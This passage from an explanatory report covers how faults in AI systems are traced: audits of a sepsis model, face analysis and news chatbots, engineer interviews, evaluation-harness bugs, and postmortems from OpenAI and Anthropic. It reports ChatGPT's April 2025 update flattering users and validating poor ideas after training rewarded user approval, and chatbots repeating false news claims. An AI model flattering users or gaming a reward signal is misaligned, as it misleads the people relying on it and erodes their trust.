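| Before doctors seemed to suspect sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The tool was no better than guessing at the time when a warning would have been most useful. Kamran and colleagues suspect *label leakage*, in which a model's inputs reveal the answer it is supposed to predict. Here, a doctor who had already recognised the illness would order antibiotics, and that order would raise the score. Some of the fall in accuracy could also come from having less information about a patient early in a stay, which would make any model do worse. Still, the timestamps in the hospital's records helped these auditors learn much more than they could have from the scores alone.

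Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in August 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had started work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the published audit can't have prompted the project. The new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis and a different type of model, and hospitals can tune it on their own patients' data.

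The updated version of Epic's sepsis model is clearly better than the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 visits to four health systems, with the old version running silently in the background. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one's was between 0.65 and 0.84. Because Epic changed the definition of sepsis, the model and the tuning together, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from correcting the labels. In August 2025, three years after the new version's release, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the original.

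Even the improved figures depend on how an auditor counts, so a vendor and a critic could honestly report different results for the same model. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. Using one score per stay, as most studies do, they got an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. This method usually takes a sepsis patient's highest score in the hours just before onset, so the auditor must already know when onset came. When the researchers instead checked each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse deals with on a ward.

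### When auditors have only the answers

The best-known audits based only on a product's outputs concern face analysis. *Gender Shades*, published in 2018, tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ told men from women in photographs of members of parliament. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* to see whether publicly naming the companies had made a difference.

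All three had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

This suggests that naming companies leads them to reduce their error rates, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The first round didn't include Amazon and Kairos, so the second can't show whether their error rates had changed. The named companies also knew which kind of test they had failed, and may have improved more on that test than on other photographs. Nor can outputs alone show what the companies changed. A shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data is the obvious possible cause of the original errors, but new data, a new model or a different cut-off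 could each have lowered the error rates. These figures describe products from 2018 and don't show how well face analysis works today.

Chatbots are harder to audit this way because there is rarely a single correct output to compare theirs with. The largest recent attempt is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", came from real searches by the broadcasters' audiences.

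Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it falsely attributed opinions to a broadcaster. They rated each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Project teams then checked for clear evidence of every significant issue.

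In total, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's high total came mostly from missing, irrelevant or unverifiable sources. The four assistants were nearly equal on accuracy, with significant issues in 18% to 22% of answers. The headline figure of 45% therefore combines misleading answers with answers that may have been true but were badly sourced. The 20% average for accuracy is a better estimate of how often the assistants misled people.

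Either figure depends heavily on the choice of questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A test with more questions about fast-moving stories would have produced worse results for every assistant.

The BBC had run a similar test on its own six months earlier, and the share of its answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, chance would rarely produce a fall that large. But the organisers had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably contained fewer developing stories, which are hard for assistants. On the other hand, the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used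 free ones, which may have hidden some improvement. The fall in significant accuracy issues, from 31% to 25%, is small enough to be due to chance.

An audit from the same year by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found the opposite trend. NewsGuard tests chatbots on false claims circulating in the news. The EBU and BBC report that it found the rate of false information had nearly doubled in the year to August 2025, while the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The two audits' results are compatible, because an assistant that stops refusing and starts searching the web could get better at ordinary questions and also repeat more falsehoods when asked about them.

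Both audits are more than a year old, and the models they tested have since changed. When the EBU published the results, it called for continuous independent monitoring and was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis.

### Tracing a fault from answers alone

Three of the four assistants told at least one broadcaster that Pope Francis was still pope, although he had died the month before. This mistake may not have had the same cause each time.

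Copilot gave the date of the pope's death in the same answer, so it evidently had the news, and the most likely fault is in how the model combined what it found. Gemini cited nothing and may have answered from what it learned in pretraining, before the pope died. ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia page about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster running the test, which suggests that its search tool returned the wrong page. These are only guesses, because an outsider sees only the links in the answer, and a model may cite a page that it didn't use. Each company's logs would show what its assistant searched for and read.

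The fall in refusals is just as hard to trace. NewsGuard connects it with the arrival of live web search, a change to the product's tools. OpenAI researchers, whom the EBU and BBC also cite, argue that models guess because training and evaluation reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. Both explanations fit the same answers, but the fault entered at one of the last stages of the pipeline if the first is right, and much earlier if the second is.

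Auditors can narrow down the source of a fault by changing one thing at a time, as a developer would in an ablation. If a product lets users turn off web search, an auditor can ask each question with and without it. A wrong answer that appears only with search on points to the search tool or to how the model uses the results. A wrong answer that appears in both cases points to the model's training or the system prompt. To separate pretraining from fine-tuning, the auditor would need checkpoints that companies rarely release.

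The wording of the questions can also cause faults that ordinary users would never see. To test how assistants treated their journalism, the broadcasters began each question with a request to use their own material, such as "Use NPR sources where possible." Few people ask for news this way, and ChatGPT's odd link to a page about Yle may well have been an attempt to comply. Many of the broadcasters also normally block AI assistants from reading their sites, but lifted the blocks for the test. Ordinary users were getting answers written without those articles, which could have made the answers better or worse than those in the test.

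A product can also change during or after an audit. The broadcasters collected all their answers within 18 days, which gave the products less time to change. By the time they published in October, however, ChatGPT's default model had gone from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Copilot and Perplexity didn't let users choose a model, so a later auditor who got different results from them couldn't tell whether a new model was the reason. Some developers avoid this problem by letting programmers call a fixed version of a model directly, but the model then runs without the consumer product's system prompt and search tool, so an auditor would miss a fault in either.

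When auditors can't access a product, they sometimes test a stand-in. One audit of Proctorio, a company that monitors students during online exams, examined the open-source vision software its product relies on. Such a test can show that a component is faulty, but the company may have corrected for the fault in its own code.

### Which audits have consequences

An audit can correctly identify a fault without leading to any change. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after audits of AI systems. They collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and also examined audits by journalists, campaign groups, government bodies, law firms, consultants and companies.

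Academic audits seldom led to visible change, though *Gender Shades* did. Most measured a problem but did little to publicise it or demand a remedy. Among academic audits of products and models, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned bias and 14% mentioned accountability. Journalists had the most impact. Their investigations helped end the use of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients for liver transplants, and contributed to a settlement that made Facebook stop using an advertising tool for housing. Campaigners and lawyers were also effective. The American Civil Liberties Union won a court order against algorithmic cuts to disability support in Idaho, and the legal non-profit Foxglove helped overturn the algorithm that had set English school-leavers' exam grades.

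Birhane and colleagues conclude that naming a specific target and making specific demands matters more in an audit than whether it takes place before or after release, or whether the auditor is inside or outside the company. Insiders see more, but the company can narrow the audit's scope or ignore the result. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit of its own product and decided what the audit would cover. The company later dropped facial analysis, but only after a privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

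The comparison is somewhat unfair to academics. The review compared hundreds of ordinary conference papers with the work of ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent newsrooms in the field. A typical newspaper story about an algorithm may have as little effect as a typical paper. Academic work can also take years to have an effect, and that effect is then hard to trace to one study.

Most of the successes were also bans, court orders or withdrawals. A judge can stop a welfare algorithm on proof that it does harm, without knowing whether the data, the specification or the software was at fault. Repairing a system takes more than proof of harm. Optum's algorithm could be repaired because the auditors knew that it predicted cost and the manufacturer was willing to help them try predicting something else.

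## Interviews and surveys of the engineers who trace faults

Engineers inside a company can see the logs, code and data that outside auditors usually lack. Companies sometimes publish an account of a single fault, but they seldom describe how they trace faults from day to day. Most public evidence about this routine work comes from researchers who questioned engineers or read their incident records.

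The most detailed account is *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025). The researchers held seven group discussions with 37 people from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. They recruited through LinkedIn, online communities for people who run machine-learning systems, and their own contacts. Participants described particular incidents, including how each was discovered and how they found the cause. The incidents mostly involved predictive models that used tabular data, not chatbots.

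### From the alarm to the cause

Engineers usually first notice a fault through the model's predictions, which six of the seven groups tracked. One team knows that its model should flag a stable share of cases, such as 5%, so a jump to 20% would mean that something was wrong with the model or the population. Predictions come near the end of the pipeline, so tracking them can reveal almost any earlier fault but does little to locate it. Other signs are less direct. One engineer noticed that a model was handling far fewer cases than usual, and found that an upstream system had been sending empty values for one of its inputs. Sometimes a colleague sees an odd result and calls.

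The engineer then has to work out whether anything is broken, because holidays and sales campaigns also change predictions. Splitting the results by customer group helps, since a national holiday should affect only one country. In one incident at a financial technology company, every group was affected, some with more false positives and others with more false negatives. This suggested an internal fault, and the cause was an outage in an upstream system.

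Next, the engineer works backwards through the data. Teams build tables from other tables, so one failed update can spoil several. Two groups had software that draws a graph of these dependencies, and one used it to spot a filter that had cut the number of samples. Five groups had no such overview and relied on memory and asking other teams. One participant spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting at the point where data entered the system.

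Along the way, the engineer looks for anything that changed shortly before the alarm. The table shows the main records that participants used.

| Record | What the engineer looks for | Groups, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Code and settings that transform the data | A filter that drops too much, or tables joined on the wrong condition | 2 |
| Graph of which tables feed which | The step where the data first looks wrong | 2 |
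| Schema of the source tables (their columns and data types) | A change that later steps did not expect | 2 |
| Running time and volume of each processing job | A job that failed or handled too little data | 2 |
| Time of each table's last update | A table that has stopped refreshing | 1 |
| Version of the rules that turn predictions into actions | A rule that runs correctly but makes no sense | 1 |

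The low counts don't prove that the other teams lacked these records, because the researchers avoided prompting for particular kinds of information. Leest and colleagues also conclude that dependency graphs greatly shorten a search. This is plausible, but it rests on participants' reports. Nobody timed engineers on the same fault with and without a graph, or checked whether the causes they settled on were right.

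### Why faults go unseen for months

One team discovered that a filter had been unintentionally excluding a quarter of its data, and thought this had gone on for a few months. Nothing had crashed in that time, and the model had kept making predictions from the remaining data.

Tracking real outcomes would catch some of these faults, and four groups tracked them. But a change to a model often has a small effect on sales or losses, which also move for many other reasons. Acting on a prediction can also hide the outcome. If a bank blocks a payment as fraudulent, it may never learn whether the payment was honest. Some teams don't act on predictions in a small share of cases, so that they can see what happens. Others said regulation or the possible losses ruled this out.

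Tracing a fault also takes longer when different teams own different stages of the system. Data engineers test the tables, machine-learning engineers watch the predictions, and analysts often write the rules that turn predictions into actions. One bank engineer estimated that there were about a hundred times as many rules as models. When a prediction shifts and nobody has measured the data at the boundary between two teams, neither team can easily tell whose stage went wrong.

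Adding more checks produces more false alarms, so one team treated a shift as serious only when several signals changed together, such as a rise in missing values in an input and a change in the predictions.

### Change records kept apart from alarms

Engineers in most of these organisations already kept provenance records by routinely versioning their code and settings, but these records were in different systems from the monitoring charts. One participant said the team tracked versions, but "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it" with shifts in the data. An engineer who sees predictions jump on Tuesday therefore has to find out by hand what each team changed on Monday.

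A monitor could instead list every recent change next to the alarm. This would probably save a lot of time, but the list would only show possible causes. If the teams together ship 20 changes a day, many harmless changes will come just before any given alarm, so the engineer would still have to run the counterfactual test on the most likely causes.

### Data cascades

Earlier interviews show how long a fault in data can take to surface. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people between May and July 2020, all of whom were building AI for uses such as cancer detection, lending and wildlife protection. Twenty-three worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the US and 14 in African countries. The researchers, who worked at Google, found them through developer communities, personal contacts and referrals. They used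 the term *data cascade* for a chain of events in which a data problem causes harm later in the pipeline.

The most common trigger, reported by 54.7% of participants, was the messiness of the physical world. Developers trained models on clean data, and then the weather moved a traffic camera or a drop of oil on a lens looked like cancer. These cascades took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after deployment. In addition, 43.4% described cascades that began because developers lacked expertise in the subject. In one case, wildlife patrollers disputed a model's predictions of where poachers would strike, and the developers learned that their data left out most past attacks.

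Conflicting incentives affected 32.1% of interviewees. Developers depended on nurses, farmers and patrollers to collect data on top of their normal work, often for little or no extra pay. Poor documentation affected 20.8%. One robotics team lost four months of medical data partly because collaborators had changed the schema without understanding its purpose. By contrast, a fish-farming team kept field notes so thorough that they included the time of a lunch break, which later explained an anomaly and saved much of an expensive dataset.

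Of the participants, 92% reported experiencing at least one cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more. These are percentages of people who recalled a problem, not of projects that had one. People remember dramatic failures better than dull ones, and they can't report faults that were never discovered. The participants also worked in fields where good data is unusually scarce, so the figures can't be applied to AI development in general.

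For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026. They chose people with direct experience and then followed referrals. Nine of the 16 worked on cars or other safety-critical AI. Participants described defects that passed through several stages, each of which looked correct, before anyone noticed. This happened even in organisations with mature development processes, partly because no one was responsible for the whole chain.

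Newer designs have made some of these faults harder to trace. Older self-driving systems had separate modules for perceiving the road, planning and steering, so an engineer could inspect what passed between them. A model that turns camera images directly into steering commands doesn't have these separate modules. One participant called this a "pixel to torque" problem, and another said diagnosis now depends on experiments.

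Developers also use models to check data when there is too much for people to inspect. One engineer's team trains a model on labelled road scenes, runs it on all of them, and sends the scenes with unusually high loss back for relabelling. This finds many mistakes, but it can miss errors that the labellers make consistently, because the model learned from the same kind of labels.

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, have introduced a new source of faults in the notes they accumulate while in use. One participant's coding agent behaved strangely until someone cleared its memory and reloaded the code. The fault was in the agent's notes, so a search of its training data would not have found it. Only three participants discussed agent memory in depth. The study also did not count how often any problem occurred, so it can't show whether data cascades have become rarer since 2020.

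### What incident tickets add

Tickets that engineers write during an incident depend less on memory than interviews and surveys do. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed tickets from Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. Customers or engineers, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the gap.

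To study causes, the researchers read a smaller set of serious incidents. In 14.5% of these, the service ran normally but its output was bad or its content filter made mistakes. The symptom often did not reveal the cause, since gibberish, for example, can come from a worn-out chip, a wrong setting or a bug. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% by changing code. They could usually restore the service faster another way, so a ticket could be closed without anyone repairing the original fault.

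The researchers included a serious incident only if its ticket had a detailed explanation of the cause. That makes sense for a study of causes, but it leaves out the incidents that engineers failed to explain, so the tickets can't show how often tracing succeeds.

A later Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), reports better detection. It examined all the incidents at two high severity levels on one service from April to June 2025, and found that monitors had caught about 74%. At least 155 of the 156 incidents produced an error code, most often for a general server failure. A fluent wrong answer produces no error code, so the 74% is weak evidence of how well monitors catch misleading answers. When an incident had several causes, the researchers recorded only the one that came first in the ticket's summary, which hides faults that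 arise from a combination of causes.

### When the evaluation software is at fault

When an engineer has ruled out the data, the code and the servers, the score that prompted the investigation may itself be wrong. Developers usually calculate scores with an *evaluation harness*, software that loads a model and test questions, collects the answers and marks them. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 57 open-source harnesses. They started from a list that practitioners maintain and added others by keyword search, keeping only active projects with at least 500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

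The researchers collected 19,638 reports from the projects' public issue pages and kept the 16,560 about running an evaluation. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sorted most of these by root cause and by the step where the problem arose. In a sample, 89% of its root causes matched those the two researchers had agreed on. The researchers had agreed on only 78% before discussing their differences, so the categories are somewhat subjective.

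The causes varied by step. During installation, incompatible computers and changes in outside software accounted for 36.2% of reports. Missing features and poor documentation accounted for 59.9% of reports from the step where users set up models, test data and scoring. At the scoring step, 25.9% of reports came from calculations that ran but gave wrong results, and 22.5% from missing checks on inputs or outputs.

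Wrong calculations made up only 8.3% of all reports, but that is still about 1,370. The true number is probably higher, because people have no reason to report a wrong score that looks reasonable. One harness was supposed to measure how well a model outlines objects in an image by dividing the area where the model's outline and the true outline overlap by the total area they cover. But it left the area that the model had marked by mistake out of the total. If a tumour covers 100 pixels and a model marks 400, including all of the tumour, the correct score is 25%, but the faulty formula gives 100%.

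In another harness, the same model, Llama 2 7B, scored 61.5% on a trivia test when one program ran it and 7.0% when a different program did. A developer who switched programs between tests might have spent weeks searching the training data for a nonexistent fault.

An easy precaution before investigating a new model is to run an old checkpoint with a known score through the current harness. If the old checkpoint's score has fallen too, the fault is in the measurement. This won't reveal a bug that was there from the start, since both scores would be wrong in the same way. To find one, the developer has to re-mark the saved answers with independently written software. Inflated scores are more dangerous than low ones because few people investigate good results. One harness gave Llama 3.1 8B nearly perfect marks for summarising until a user compared them with published results. Only five of the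 57 harnesses could automatically warn users when a score fell between runs.

### Teams that run AI agents

Many teams that build agents have no fixed test. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the 86 survey responses about agents in use or on trial. They recruited the teams through professional contacts and referrals, and the survey respondents through events, an online course and social media.

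Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers and relied on user feedback, live monitoring and comparisons between versions. In the survey, 74% said people checked the agent's output, but only 31 respondents answered that question. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Some agents' mistakes come to light late. For example, a team whose agent handles insurance approvals may learn of an error only when a patient's approval is delayed or someone loses money.

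Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models from other companies, so they couldn't trace a fault into training. New versions of these models sometimes broke working agents, and some teams kept an old version running alongside the new one. Having both versions also helps a team trace faults, because it can send the same request to each. If only the new version fails, the upgrade exposed the fault, but the cause may still be the team's own prompt, which may have depended on a quirk of the old model.

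*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of diagnosing an agent's failures as reading a few records of its runs and guessing at the cause. This description doesn't come from a survey, but the method can easily miss rare faults. If a fault affects 2% of runs, an engineer who reads 20 records chosen at random has only a one-in-three chance of seeing it. The paper instead uses a group of AI agents to propose explanations and test them across the whole collection of records. Experts who used the resulting reports raised an agent's performance by 30.4 percentage points over the original version, but that comparison doesn't show how much they would have gained by reading the records themselves.

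## Company reports on faults traced to training, serving and product changes

AI developers rarely release their incident tickets, but they sometimes publish an account of what caused a conspicuous failure. Four such accounts, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, are detailed enough for a reader to follow a fault from the first complaint to the repair.

### OpenAI's flattering update

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The article reports that in March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, received a series of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, and he asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April, and complaints about flattery began right away.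 For example, when a user jokingly asked whether a café for soggy cereal was a good business idea, the chatbot answered that it had potential.

Before the release, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes. They chose the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety and tried them on a small share of users. These users preferred the answers of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought it felt off.

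*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement OpenAI published the following week, oversimplified the cause by attributing the fault to an emphasis on short-term feedback. On 2 May OpenAI gave a fuller account, which listed several changes, including a signal from users' ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

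OpenAI has published little evidence for its explanation of the flattery in HH, which it called an early assessment. Staff met on the Monday after the release, reviewed the changes that went into the model, and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The counterfactual test requires measuring how much the model flatters with each change removed, and nobody has published those measurements. The fault probably originated in reinforcement learning, but outsiders can't tell how much of it came from the user ratings and how much from the other changes.

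OpenAI did not test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI tested for hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress, and a bad result would not normally have blocked a release. The trial with users was a poor substitute for a sycophancy test because it also counted thumbs-up ratings, so it favoured the same flattery as the training did.

The remaining check was staff trying the model by hand. OpenAI reports that some of them were worried about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. Even so, OpenAI's report alone makes the warning seem vaguer than it was.

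Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began a rollback that took about 24 hours. They restored a version from late March, known to staff as GG. GG was one of the last couple of updates, which Altman had just described as too sycophantic, but OpenAI chose it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore undid the sudden worsening but left a milder form of the same fault. Experts had told Fortune that fully fixing the problem would take larger changes to how developers train models. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less likely to validate whatever users said.

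OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is only testers' impressions.

### OpenAI's goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

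The numbers didn't seem alarming at the time. After GPT-5.4 came out, both users and staff noticed many more mentions of these creatures. Most were in responses to people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, so a Nerdy response contained on average about 78 times as many as other responses did. If the models had simply picked up an internet fashion, the mentions should have been spread fairly evenly across conversations.

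The evidence pointed to the Nerdy personality but did not show which stage was at fault. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of the goblin mentions. To look for a cause in training, staff used Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the creature-word outputs in 76.2% of the datasets.

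This is the best evidence in the case because the comparison holds the task constant. It doesn't quite isolate the effect of the word, though, because an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answer and scoring it again would be an easy way to separate the effect of the word from that of the tone. OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

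The harder puzzle was why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, since the reward applied only with it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It concluded that the habit had transferred from one to the other. Reuse of outputs may then have made things worse:

1. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the high-scoring answers contain goblins.
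2. The model produces goblins more often.
3. Developers use some of its answers as supervised fine-tuning examples.
4. The next model learns the habit from those examples, before any reward is applied.

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did even without Nerdy, which fits the explanation that reused examples contributed. But OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the faulty reward, so the reward could also have affected this model directly. OpenAI has not measured how much the reused examples contributed.

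The goblins inspired an experiment on when such habits spread. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then counted the mentions under other prompts. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but spread little when it was one of certain more distinctive prompts. They repeated this with 15 prompts and four behaviours, including flattery. The further a prompt moved a model's activations from their default state, the less the habit learned under it spread (correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two models).

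Earlier training also affected how far a habit spread. In one test, the researchers first taught a model to respond under a playful prompt as it would with no special instructions, then trained a habit under that prompt. Flattery spread much further, and the gap between its rate under the playful prompt and its average rate under other prompts shrank from 26 percentage points to under 6. For the goblin habit, the gap shrank only from 62 points to 51. The researchers trained these habits by fine-tuning on examples, while OpenAI's came from reinforcement learning, so the experiment makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible but can't confirm it.

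OpenAI reports that no evaluation score fell and no training metric spiked, and it doesn't name a check that it missed. Counting unusual words in each new model's answers, with and without each personality, would have been easy and would probably have caught the habit. The November check was in effect such a count, but nobody followed it up.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but these changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees who tried that model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, so the company added an instruction against them. Outsiders soon found the instruction in Codex's public files. Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* quotes a report that it appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions. The blogger Willison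 (2026) posted the instruction on 28 April, and the next day OpenAI published its explanation, along with a command that removes it. Anyone can therefore run Codex with and without the instruction to see how much of the habit remains in the weights.

### Anthropic's three serving faults

In early August 2025, some users told Anthropic that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the complaints it regularly receives. It opened an investigation late in the month, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

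By 26 August, three faults were affecting Anthropic's models. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 25 August, engineers misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so an answer to an English question might have Thai in the middle. A compiler fault followed on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates). The symptoms differed between models and platforms, and together they looked like random variation.

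The routing system made the reports even more contradictory. A server that answered a user's first message usually answered the follow-ups too, so a few people kept getting bad answers while most got none. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but engineers did not immediately connect them to the change. At the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the incident.

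The compiler fault was the hardest to trace. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the serving software keeps only the most likely words before choosing among them at random. To save time, Anthropic's software found the most likely words by an approximate method, which returned completely wrong results with certain batch sizes and settings. The fault stayed hidden until engineers removed an older workaround. Even then, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could appear or disappear when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

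Anthropic confirmed the source of the fault with a short program that reproduced it. The program gave correct results on ordinary processors, and Anthropic sent it to the engineers responsible for the compiler. Anthropic has said less about how it identified the other two faults, beyond crediting users who sent specific examples. All three faults originated in serving. A further clue was that the same model did well on one platform and badly on another. Misrouting peaked at only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

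Anthropic ran benchmarks and released changes to small groups first, but it did not test answer quality on the live servers. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores only the final answer can miss a word dropped earlier in the response. Engineers also had no good way to link complaints to recent changes.

Anthropic rolled back the misconfiguration on 2 September and deployed a routing fix on 4 September. It rolled back the compiler-related change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September. Engineers could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too, as a precaution. They then replaced the approximate method with an exact one, having found that the exact method no longer reduced speed much. The company added a test for out-of-place characters and promised to run quality tests continuously on its production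 systems.

### Anthropic's changes to Claude Code

In early March 2026, users of Claude Code began to complain that it seemed less intelligent. Later, some found it forgetful and repetitive, and others said they were using up their allowance too fast. Anthropic again had trouble distinguishing these complaints from ordinary variation, and at first neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems.

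The company eventually found three causes. On 4 March, it lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. On 26 March, it shipped a caching bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between actions to 25 words and most final replies to 100 words.

The caching bug made the assistant forgetful. It also changed the stored conversation, so the system had to process much of it again on each turn, which Anthropic believes is why users' allowances ran out so quickly. Complaints about the two problems had seemed to have separate causes. Staff struggled to reproduce the bug because of two unrelated experiments, one of which changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most sessions. They took more than a week to find and confirm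 the cause.

The decisive evidence against the prompt line came from ablations, in which engineers removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Testing many lines on many evaluations will produce a few drops of this size by chance, and Anthropic has not published the number of questions or the variation between runs. Chance is less likely, though, because the drop appeared in both models. Removing one line also took so little effort that Anthropic did not need to be sure.

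All three faults originated in the product around the model, and Anthropic quickly confirmed that the model's programming interface was unaffected. Weeks of testing had found nothing wrong with the prompt line because the evaluations were too narrow. The caching bug got past code reviews, automated tests and staff who were often running a different build from the public one. Tests of the reasoning effort change had correctly shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and Anthropic accepted that trade-off. But it had misjudged what users wanted, and most kept the default even after it made the setting more visible.

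Anthropic restored the higher effort on 7 April, fixed the caching bug on 10 April and removed the prompt line on 20 April. It promised to have more employees use the public build, to run broad tests for each model whenever it changes the prompt, and to release risky changes gradually.

### Comparing the four cases

| | Flattery | Goblins | Serving faults | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | Odd emails in March, then public complaints | Complaints of overfamiliarity and a researcher's own sightings | Scattered complaints from users | Complaints of lower intelligence |
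| False leads | Good test scores and a successful trial | Small numbers at first, then a playful system prompt | Three faults that together looked like random variation | Experiments that hid the caching bug from staff |
| Decisive evidence | Staff's review of the changes; no published measurements | Reward scores for outputs with and without creature words | For the compiler fault, a short program that reproduced it | For the prompt line, ablations |
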